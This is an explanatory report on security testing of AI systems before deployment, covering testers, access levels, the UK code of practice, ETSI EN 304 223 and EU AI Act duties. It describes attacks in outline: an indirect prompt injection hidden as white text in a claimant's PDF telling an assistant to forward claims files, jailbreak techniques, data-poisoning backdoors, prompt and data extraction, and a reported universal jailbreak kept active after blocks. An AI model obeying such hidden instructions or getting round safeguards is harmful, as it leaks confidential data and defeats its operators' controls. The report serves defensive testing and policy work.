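# Security testing of AI systems before deployment: who tests, how developers help, and what operators are told

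## What a security test of an AI system is and who can carry it out

A security test of an AI system is an attempt to find ways an attacker could make the system leak data, take unauthorised actions or drop its safeguards. Companies have long tested ordinary software for similar weaknesses. AI systems need additional tests because a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and increasingly operates other software, receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of AI applications to this mixing. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant only for data.

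### From developer to end-user

The developer creates or adapts a model. The operator deploys it in its own systems or service, and end-users are the employees or customers who use it. One organisation can hold more than one role. A software company that builds an AI system and runs it in-house is both developer and operator under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

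An imaginary insurer receives its claims by email and rents a model to help with them. Its engineers write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every message. They connect the model to the claims database and the mailbox, and let it send replies and approve small payments. The model, together with its instructions, data sources, tools and permissions, is now an application that the model's developer has never seen.

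Suppose the developer tested the model thoroughly and it refused every request for malware or stolen card numbers. A claimant then sends the insurer a PDF with an instruction, in white text on a white page, to forward the last ten claims files to a given address. The danger comes from combining a stranger's text, a confidential database and an outgoing mailbox, none of which were in the developer's tests. The instruction is harmless by itself. Office workers forward files all day, and a model that refused to do so would be useless to the insurer.

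Vassilev and colleagues list where an application opens such routes to attackers. An attacker may override the system prompt, or plant text in a document or web page that the application fetches while it runs. Other software may execute the model's output before anyone checks it. Agents work through a task in many steps and feed the result of each step back into the model's input, so one bad document can redirect all the later steps. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, therefore requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This limits the damage from a successful attack. Somebody has to try an attack on the finished application to find out whether it succeeds.

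### The main attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or the claimant's PDF. The user may then be innocent, and the attacker needs no account on the system.

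A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. Vassilev and colleagues describe simple manual jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play an unscrupulous character or translating the request into a language that the safety training may not have covered. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks by altering a string of characters until the model complies. Strings that work on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, sometimes work on closed models too.

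In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data on which a developer trains a model. Much of that data comes from the web, and an attacker may be able to buy domains that a published dataset points to and replace the pages. This can create a backdoor, such as a phrase that unlocks the model for anyone who knows it. The phrase could be anything, so the insurer would have little chance of finding it and needs the developer's tests as well as its own.

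Extraction attacks take information out of a system. With the right opening words, an attacker can sometimes get a model to repeat passages of its training data, including email addresses and phone numbers. Other queries reveal parts of the model's architecture or parameters, which makes further attacks easier. Extraction attacks can also expose operators' secrets. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The same techniques can extract rows from a database that the application consults.

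### Kinds of test and what they deliver

A penetration test is a time-limited attack on a system, within an agreed scope, that ends in a report of weaknesses. The insurer would set the dates and name the systems that are off limits. It would expect the report to list each weakness, with the steps to reproduce it and advice on fixing it. The method comes from conventional security and suits a whole application, where an attacker may get in through a weakness that has little to do with the model, such as a badly configured mailbox.

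Red teaming is a looser term for testing in which people or programs play the attacker. It typically produces a set of specific attacks and a record of how each one went. One success proves that an attack is possible, but finding none proves much less, since a different team might have succeeded. Programs can do some of this work. One model writes attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges whether each attack succeeded, with no person needed to refine the attempts.

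An automated test suite is a fixed collection of test items that a program runs and scores. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines automated evaluations as repeatable methods that score each item without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the scorer. For security, the main result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. An operator can rerun the suite after every update and compare one model with another, which is hard to do with a red team's anecdotal findings. However, a fixed suite contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

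Success rates are also easy to misread. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed and the attacker can try 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a defence that stops one version of an attack may also stop the other 19. An operator can therefore learn little from a success rate without knowing the number of tries and the attacker's resources.

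Vassilev and colleagues caution that all current methods for such testing, including bug bounties (in which a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report), may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could achieve. They also caution that the results describe the system only at the time of the test, and that a new attack or a change to the model can invalidate them.

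### Security tests and capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into other systems, but not how easily an attacker can subvert the model itself. The two are easy to confuse with hacking, where one report may cover both the model's skill at attacking computers and the strength of the safeguards meant to stop people from using that skill.

Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its safeguards require opposite set-ups. A capability test needs the model's strongest performance, and refusals lower the score of a model that could have done the task. A safeguard test needs the safeguards switched on, in the configuration that users will meet. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about capabilities from claims about safeguards and recommends that every report state which kind it supports.

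The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests both capability and security, and OpenAI describes an example of each. In a capability test on a cyber range, a practice network for attacks, the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is only a lower bound. The institute also made a serious security finding in its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom set-up that carried the pattern from one turn to the next and kept it active after a block.

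Even so, it would not solve the insurer's problem, because the jailbreak concerns users who want the model's help to attack somebody else, while the insurer is worried about a stranger turning its own application against it. The UK AI Security Institute's priorities include misuse (which covers chemical, biological and cyber harms), societal impacts and autonomous systems. An operator who hears that a government institute tested a model should ask which of these it tested for.

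### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

The developer's own staff usually test a model first, and they know it best. The developer pays them and decides what to publish, commonly in a system card, the document that reports a new model's tests and known limits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes internal teams that assess capabilities and then mitigations, with outsiders brought in where appropriate to confirm claims or add expertise. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This leads to bias, and the findings may not hold outside the setting in which the company produced them.

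Unlike most other testers, the operator's staff have access to the finished application. The operator pays for the test and owns the findings, subject to its contract with the developer. Few companies have much reason to publicize security flaws in their own service, so other operators of the same model will seldom hear about them.

A paid contractor works for whoever hires it, developer or operator, and the contract determines what it may publish, which makes independence difficult. Anthropic, for example, is paying the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work that will include red teaming models and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how such evaluators should report their findings. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself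 thinks pooled or government money would be better.

Government institutes are publicly funded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Institutes can publish in their own name, but they withhold some details. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency by default. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should still withhold sensitive details such as insights into jailbreaks. This is sound, since people could use a published jailbreak, but an operator may then learn that a weakness exists without learning how to check its own application for it.

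Nonprofit evaluators have depended largely on philanthropy. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that the AI companies would pay into. What a nonprofit can publish depends on the terms it negotiates. METR, which evaluates advanced models, will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto them. It can demand redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

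Members of the public can also test a system, through a competition or a bug bounty. A sponsor, often the developer, funds the prizes, and the organiser's rules determine what participants may reveal. A crowd includes a wider variety of attackers than a hired team, though participants normally see no more of the system than a customer would.

### Access, information and time

What a tester can find depends heavily on the access the developer provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort this access into levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They had capability evaluations in mind, but the levels also apply fairly well to security tests.

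| Access | What the tester can do | Strengths and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Use the released product like any customer | Usage limits cap the number of attempts, and any finding comes after release |
| Early black-box access | Send inputs and read outputs before release, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The developer can still fix what the tester finds, but sampling cannot cover all possible inputs |
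| Black-box access with safeguards off | Query a "helpful-only" version without safety training, or disable the filters around the model | Shows what the safeguards were holding back |
| Grey-box access | See the filters' responses and the probabilities behind each word, or train the model further on chosen data | Allows stronger attacks, at more risk to the developer's secrets |
| White-box access | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Gives the most accurate results and carries the largest risk of leaks |

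In a security test, a version of the AI system with its safeguards off is mainly useful for diagnosis. If an attack works on that version but fails on the normal one, the safeguards stopped it, and an operator should plan for somebody getting past them. Results from the version without safeguards alone do not describe the product operators will buy.

Testers need documents as well as access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that even a cautious developer share the system prompt and a list of the model's tools and permissions. They suggest that a more open developer also share the architecture of its filters, or full internal test reports with transcripts. Time is often the scarcest resource. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and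 Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers mostly find the obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to build new methods or rerun a test that failed.

Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access. A tester's notes on how to bypass a filter would be valuable to a criminal, and supervising outsiders takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire automatically can contain most of the risk. For now, companies largely decide how much access to give. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, reported that outside access was often black-box only and remained at the developer's discretion. Some evaluators have since gained much more access. Сизов reported that METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and internal tools.

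An operator can ask three questions to judge how useful a test is to it. The first is who did the testing, who paid them and who controlled publication. The second is what access, documents, staff time and fixes the developer provided. The third is what operators learned, and when. ETSI addresses all three by requiring operators to test before deployment with the developer's support, and by recommending independent testers and the sharing of the developer's findings. Timing is easy to overlook. The insurer can easily act on a warning that arrives before it connects the mailbox, but afterwards it has to rework a running service, and the claims files may already be gone.

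## The UK code of practice and the European standard EN 304 223

The UK government published its voluntary code on the security of AI systems in January 2025. By the end of that year ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, had turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The rules on testing, Principle 9 in both documents, hardly changed.

### From a UK draft to a European Standard

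The code grew out of guidelines for secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with its US counterpart and other agencies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used them to write a draft code and consulted on the draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out a plan to finish the code and then make it the basis of a global standard.

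DSIT had evidence that operators needed help. Of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no cyber security practices specific to AI. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI companies, 39% said no and another 33% were unsure. Businesses without such expectations are unlikely to ask a developer for test results.

The final code came out on 31 January 2025. DSIT took it to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). In April 2025 ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It contains 13 principles, which break down into 72 items that an organisation can track (ETSI, 2025).

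A European Standard needs wider agreement than a technical specification. National standards organisations voted for the text in an approval procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. Provision 5.2.5-2 of the European Standard, on operators' tests, repeats provision 9.2 of the UK code word for word, so a British consultation in the summer of 2024 in effect settled what the European text would require on testing.

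### Legal force and missing parts

A developer does not break the law merely by ignoring EN 304 223, because a European Standard is not a law. Two companies can make it binding between themselves by writing it into a contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, but that deadline does not bind companies. Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025, and the Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no directives or regulations that it supports. ETSI notes that the standard's developers and operators can be "providers" and "deployers" under the EU AI Act, but cites the Act only as background.

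In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. DSIT expects anyone who wants to adhere to the code to meet at least the requirements, so an organisation could skip every recommendation and still say that it follows the code.

There is no agreed way to check such a statement yet. ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance with EN 304 223. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. It is easy to confuse with TS 104 008, an ETSI specification from January 2026, which ETSI (2026) describes as a method for automated, continuous assessment of the quality, safety and transparency of AI systems as well as their security.

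When the UK government published the code, it promised to update the code and its guide to match ETSI's eventual standard. Wired-Gov said in January 2026 that this would happen soon, but no new version seems to have appeared since. The delay matters little for testing, because the two texts already agree.

### Principle 9, provision by provision

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model, application and system before release, as part of a security assessment. This applies both to the company that trains a model and to a software firm that builds a product on it. ETSI does not specify the kind of test, its length or a pass mark. On its own, the provision would allow a developer to run a short test, find serious weaknesses and release the model anyway. That is harder to defend under a separate provision, which requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand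 attacks.

Provision 5.2.5-2 requires operators to test a system before they deploy it, "with support from Developers". This may be the most important sentence in Principle 9 for security, since only the operator has the finished application. However, the wording has two weaknesses. First, it refers to "testing" in general, while the next provision refers to "security testing", so an operator could argue that checking the accuracy of the answers is enough. That would be a strained reading of a security standard, but the text doesn't rule it out. Second, the duty falls on the operator. If a small insurer asks a large developer for help and gets no reply, it is unclear which of them has failed to meet the standard.

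Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends that developers and system operators use independent security testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". The condition about skills is useful because a tester experienced in breaking into web servers may never have written a prompt injection.

Provision 5.2.5-3 recommends that developers share their test findings with operators to inform the operators' own testing. The findings can only do so if they arrive before the operator tests, but ETSI sets no deadline. Principle 9 doesn't cover operators sharing findings with developers. Elsewhere, the standard requires both to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so an operator can at least find out where to send its findings.

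The last two provisions, 5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1, treat the operator as a possible attacker. Developers should check that a model's outputs do not let operators or end-users reverse engineer its non-public parts or its training data, or gain unintended influence over the system. This is in tension with the recommendation to share findings, because a report explaining how testers extracted training data would show a dishonest operator how to repeat the attack. A cautious developer could cite that risk as a reason to share little.

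### Related duties elsewhere in the standard

Other principles fill some of these gaps.

| Provision | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-2 | Tell operators about security threats that the developer cannot resolve | shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them (developers and operators) | shall |
| 5.4.1-1 | Provide security updates where possible, and notify operators | shall |
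| 5.2.4-1 | Make design and maintenance documents available to operators | should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Repeat security testing after a major update | should |
| 5.4.1-3 | Help operators evaluate model changes, for example with preview access | should |

The duty to report unresolved threats does the most to make up for the weak provision on findings. Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents, and can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The developer may withhold its test report, but it must tell operators about the threat so they can plan for it. Operators must then tell their end-users.

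The insurer might not learn much this way. A detailed description of the risk, its potential impact and recommended actions is again only recommended ("should"), so a single sentence warning that the model may follow instructions in documents would arguably comply. The developer also judges which threats it "cannot" resolve, and it might leave out a weakness that it expects to fix in three months.

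Under the rule on re-running evaluations, an operator cannot rely only on the developer's results. However, it can repeat a test only if it has the test items and knows how the developer ran them, and the developer is free to withhold both. If the developer withholds either, the operator has to build its own test.

Operators have the least protection when a model is updated. An operator that rents a model over the internet may find that the developer has replaced it with a newer version, and a defence that worked on the old one may fail. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but doesn't define "major". An operator is safer assuming that nobody has to retest, because this softer provision would have little purpose if every updated model counted as a new release under the firm duty in provision 5.2.5-1. ETSI also recommends, but does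 not require, that developers provide preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on the old model for a while. Either would give the operator time to run its own tests.

Operators have some leverage over developers. If an operator chooses a model that is poorly documented or poorly secured, it shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with end-users. A developer that withholds documentation therefore creates work for its customers, some of whom may prefer a more open competitor.

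### Undefined terms

ETSI defines "data poisoning" and "system prompt", but not "independent". An outside consultancy would presumably qualify as independent, but so might a security team in another department of the developer, or a contractor that depends on the developer for most of its income. The market for outside testing is also unsettled. In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government was still exploring how to support high-quality third-party assurance.

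The standard gives no direct example of "support", which could mean a help page, a week of an engineer's time, a test account with higher usage limits, or a version of the model with its safeguards off. The closest is the preview access in provision 5.4.1-3, which concerns changes to a model already in use. Provision 5.3.1-2 requires an external developer to give operators "all necessary information" for writing guidance for end-users, but not for security tests.

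The third gap is that the recommendation does not specify how much of the findings a developer must share. A developer could send the full report with every successful attack, or a paragraph saying that testers found some weaknesses and engineers are working on them. Principle 9 neither requires nor recommends disclosing the number of attempts behind a success rate or the attacker's resources.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these terms open. The same text has to apply to a council's chatbot and to a company that trains the largest models, and support that is practical for ten customers may be impossible for a million. DSIT also wanted to avoid a prescriptive code. But this leaves operators to negotiate the details themselves. The insurer could ask for a contract that names a date for receiving the test report, a contact for technical questions and a notice period before each model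 change. A large customer may well get such terms, while a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard conditions.

### A chatbot that reads PDFs

DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The guide isn't binding, and organisations can meet the code in other ways. It applies the provisions one at a time to four imaginary projects. The first is a chatbot for staff and customers, built on a language model that an outside provider offers over the internet. The chatbot accepts uploaded PDFs, which makes it very similar to the insurer's claims assistant.

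The work starts with a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the system and how. Before release, the developers test the chatbot against the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) list of ten major risks for language model applications. They concentrate on uploaded PDFs because the threat model includes indirect prompt injection through these files. A tester would upload PDFs with hidden instructions and see whether the chatbot follows them. The developers also look for ordinary weaknesses in the application and the platform it runs on.

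Before deployment, further tests check whether the chatbot can handle heavy traffic, gives accurate answers and resists common attacks from the OWASP list. Sotiropoulos wants these tests automated in the development process so that they run again when the software changes. The company also expands its annual penetration test to include injection through PDFs. The model provider may change the model several times between annual tests, and during that time the company has only its automated tests.

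The outside testers in the example are accredited penetration testers who examine the application and its programming interface. Their contract explicitly includes the OWASP list in the scope. Without that clause, they might test the login page thoroughly but not test PDF uploads at all.

Finally, the developers tell operators which vulnerabilities the tests found and how they plan to mitigate them. An operator that learns of an unsolved problem with PDFs could then turn off uploads until the fix arrives, or keep the chatbot away from confidential files.

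The example is practical, and a small company could follow most of it, but it gives much less detail about the provider of the underlying model. Under the code, both the chatbot company and the model provider it depends on are developers. For the provision on testing "with support from Developers", Sotiropoulos lists tests for all four projects but doesn't describe what support a developer gives. On re-running evaluations, the advice to the chatbot company is to consult the provider's evaluations or create its own, and to run them for major model upgrades. A company whose provider publishes nothing useful would have to create its own.

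In the guide's fraud-detection project, a software company takes an openly available model and trains it further to spot fraudulent payments. Its testers concentrate on a different kind of attack, evasion, in which a criminal shapes a transaction so that the model classes it as legitimate. In the guide's best example of a finding worth sharing, the developers tell operators that the system rejects fewer evasion attacks when the payment goes to a vendor the customer has already used legitimately. An operator can respond immediately by adding a second check for large payments to familiar vendors.

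In the platform example, a technology company sells access to its own large model. It tests for jailbreaks, extraction attacks and memorised training data, and hires reputable external red teamers. It gives customers detailed reports of the results and guidelines for deploying the model securely. If real providers did this, the chatbot company would have much of what it lacks.

In the fourth project, a small organisation releases its model openly. It combines light internal red teaming with testing by volunteers from the open-source community, and pays outside experts if it can afford them. It publishes a summary of the findings and gives customers more detail on request. Anyone who downloads the model without becoming a customer gets only the summary, and this may include most operators of an open-weight model.

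Sotiropoulos leaves out how to verify that an organisation has met each provision, saying that standards bodies have their own process for this. TS 104 216 is meant to cover verification, but ETSI has not yet published it. Until it does, assessors have no official basis for deciding whether volunteers from the open-source community count as independent testers.

### What the consultation changed

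DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question on the plan for a code followed by a global standard, 80% supported it, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support for each of the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Of the 104 respondents who gave an opinion on the testing principle, 88% supported it. DSIT later added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models.

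These percentages count submissions, not companies. Many responses came from trade bodies that spoke for a large number of members, so a single response could cover members who disagreed. techUK (2024), which represents technology companies in the UK, reported that some members agreed with the government's approach but that most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code. It wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards first and then look for gaps. It also warned that using the AI code alongside a separate code for software vendors would take significant effort.

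Supporters of the testing principle still wanted changes to it, and DSIT rewrote much of it.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests before release | shall | shall |
| Operators' tests before deployment | no provision | shall, with developers' support |
| Developers' help with tests after deployment | shall "work closely" with operators | no provision in Principle 9 |
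| Red teaming or other adversarial testing | should | removed |
| Testers | should be suitably skilled and, where possible, independent and external | should be independent and have relevant skills |
| Benchmarking by developers | should | removed |
| Sharing findings with operators | should | should |

The final text gives operators a clear duty to test before deployment, which the draft lacked. Developers' obligations became vaguer. The draft made developers responsible for working closely with operators on later tests, but the final text has only a phrase about support. In the recommendation on testers, the final text drops the words "where possible", which strengthens it, but also drops "external", which makes it easier for an in-house team to qualify.

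DSIT explained that some respondents had found the draft too prescriptive, particularly because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. That is a fair reason not to prescribe a method, but a less convincing one for dropping red teaming altogether, because the draft only recommended it and already allowed "other adversarial testing" instead. Sotiropoulos' guide still includes red teaming, but organisations do not have to follow the guide.

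Many respondents wanted more detail. Of 107 respondents asked whether the draft gave organisations enough to improve their security, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority in favour, although it is less than half. DSIT cited respondents' backing for the existing level of detail when it declined to add more sub-provisions, and put the detail in the guide instead. Terms such as "support" therefore stayed undefined in the part that organisations have to follow.

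HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and sells security testing, argued during the consultation for outside validation and AI red teaming. In *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Booth and Woolslayer welcome the result on the company's behalf and offer its assessments as a way of meeting provisions 9.1 and 9.2.1. They describe independent security validation as a requirement of the code, which makes the code sound stricter than it is. HackerOne has an obvious interest in more outside testing, but its argument that outsiders find what insiders miss is still a good one.

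Respondents worried more about skills and money than about the principle of testing. Some doubted that the market could supply enough people with the right skills, and techUK pointed to a significant shortage of people able to assure the security of AI systems. DSIT replied that it had commissioned a study of the UK market, which found a significant number of firms offering services that match parts of the code. It also pointed to its work on cyber security training. A count of firms doesn't show whether they have enough experienced testers, or whether a small business could afford their services.

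Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them. DSIT pointed small firms to the guide and noted that ETSI's standards are free to download. It also argued that good security costs less than a successful attack. Very few respondents supplied figures, and DSIT gave none in its reply, so a small company still could not learn from the exchange what an independent test costs.

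## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and, unlike EN 304 223, is mandatory. It requires developers of the most advanced models to test them by attacking them, and to document the results for the authorities. Companies that build products on those models are entitled to much less information about the results.

The Act calls developers "providers" and operators "deployers". It also uses the term "downstream providers" for those that build an AI system around a model, often one from another company. The insurer with the claims assistant is a deployer and, because its own engineers built the application, also a downstream provider. If it had bought a finished claims product, it would be only a deployer, and the Act's rules for models would not entitle it to any documents from the model's developer.

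### Adversarial testing under Article 55

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk of serious damage across the EU, for example to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the 2024 text, a model was presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

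*Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (quoted from the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk). The article doesn't specify who carries out the tests, so a developer can use its own staff. It also sets no minimum number of attacks and no pass mark.

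The tests are meant only to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent clearly falls within that purpose. A hidden instruction that makes one insurer's assistant forward ten claims files probably doesn't, although the same weakness in thousands of companies at once might. Article 55 also requires cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, but not for the applications that customers build.

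Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a standard written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The standard could take years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

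### When the code requires outside evaluators

Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Its rules on testing are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also check whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them through further training. Prompt injection is not one of the four risks, so a developer would have to test for it only where it could lead to one of them. Tests should match how customers are expected to use the model, including its tools. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to their mailboxes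 therefore has some reason to test it with a mailbox connected.

The code goes further than Article 55 on who does the testing. In addition to their own evaluations, signatories must have independent external evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market. The code defines "independent external", which EN 304 223 does not. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition doesn't rule out payment as such, so a large consultancy could probably accept a fee and still qualify, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer could not.

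Evaluators must know the risk in question and have experience evaluating models. They need their own information security procedures, and must agree to confidentiality if the work exposes them to commercial secrets. Samwald and colleagues suggest that members of an evaluation team have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. These are only indications, so a talented hacker without a degree could still qualify.

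Under the code, developers should give evaluators access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, along with enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. The code's benchmark of 20 business days also applies to these evaluators. However, "as appropriate" qualifies much of this list, and the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate.

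A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the code came out or have been through the full assessment. The new model must present no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk.

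The second exception could cover many models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model together. The smaller ones may qualify if the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others. This is reasonable for bioweapons, since a less capable model gives a terrorist less help. It is much less reassuring for an operator, because a smaller model may be easier to fool with a hidden instruction than the large one that outsiders tested.

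According to The Decoder, an early draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as one possible tester. Under the final rule on external evaluations, the developer finds and appoints its evaluators.

Outside testing should continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. An operator may therefore learn about a weakness from an evaluator even if the developer would have preferred not to disclose it.

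### Annex XI and Annex XII compared

*Article 53* (European Commission text) requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office and national authorities, which receive it on request. The other is for downstream providers, and developers must make it available without waiting for an official request. *Annex XI* (Future of Life Institute text) lists the minimum contents of the documents for authorities, and *Annex XII* (European Commission text) lists those for downstream providers.

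| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | yes | yes |
| Acceptable use policy, release date, distribution and licence | yes | yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | yes | yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | yes | yes, with maximum size |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software; relevant software versions | not listed | yes |
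| Technical means needed for integration | yes | yes |
| Training, testing and validation data | detailed, including checks for unsuitable sources | type, origin and curation |
| Training methods and main design choices | yes | not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | yes | not listed |
| Evaluation methods and results | yes, for systemic-risk models | not listed |
| Measures for internal or external adversarial testing | yes, for systemic-risk models | not listed |
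| How software components fit together | yes, for systemic-risk models | not listed |

Annex XI's line on adversarial testing covers only the "measures put in place" to conduct it. The results belong under the line on evaluation results, since Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation. Annex XII has no line on adversarial testing or evaluation results. Under Annex XII, the insurer is entitled to know the longest document the model can read, but not how often a hidden instruction in a document succeeded in the developer's tests.

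The code keeps the same division. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories can fill in to meet their documentation duties, marks which recipients get each item and has no row for evaluation or attack results. Annex XII appears to entitle downstream providers to the number of parameters, but the form reserves the exact figure for the AI Office and gives downstream providers only a range, such as 5 to 15 billion.

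Signatories send their test results to the AI Office in a separate Model Report. It must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, a description of how the tests worked and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later, so even the regulator may see the detailed results after operators have started using the model.

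The AI Office can't simply forward the report to the insurer, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other business information. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't need to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Many developers publish more in their system cards, but neither annex requires them to give operators their attack results.

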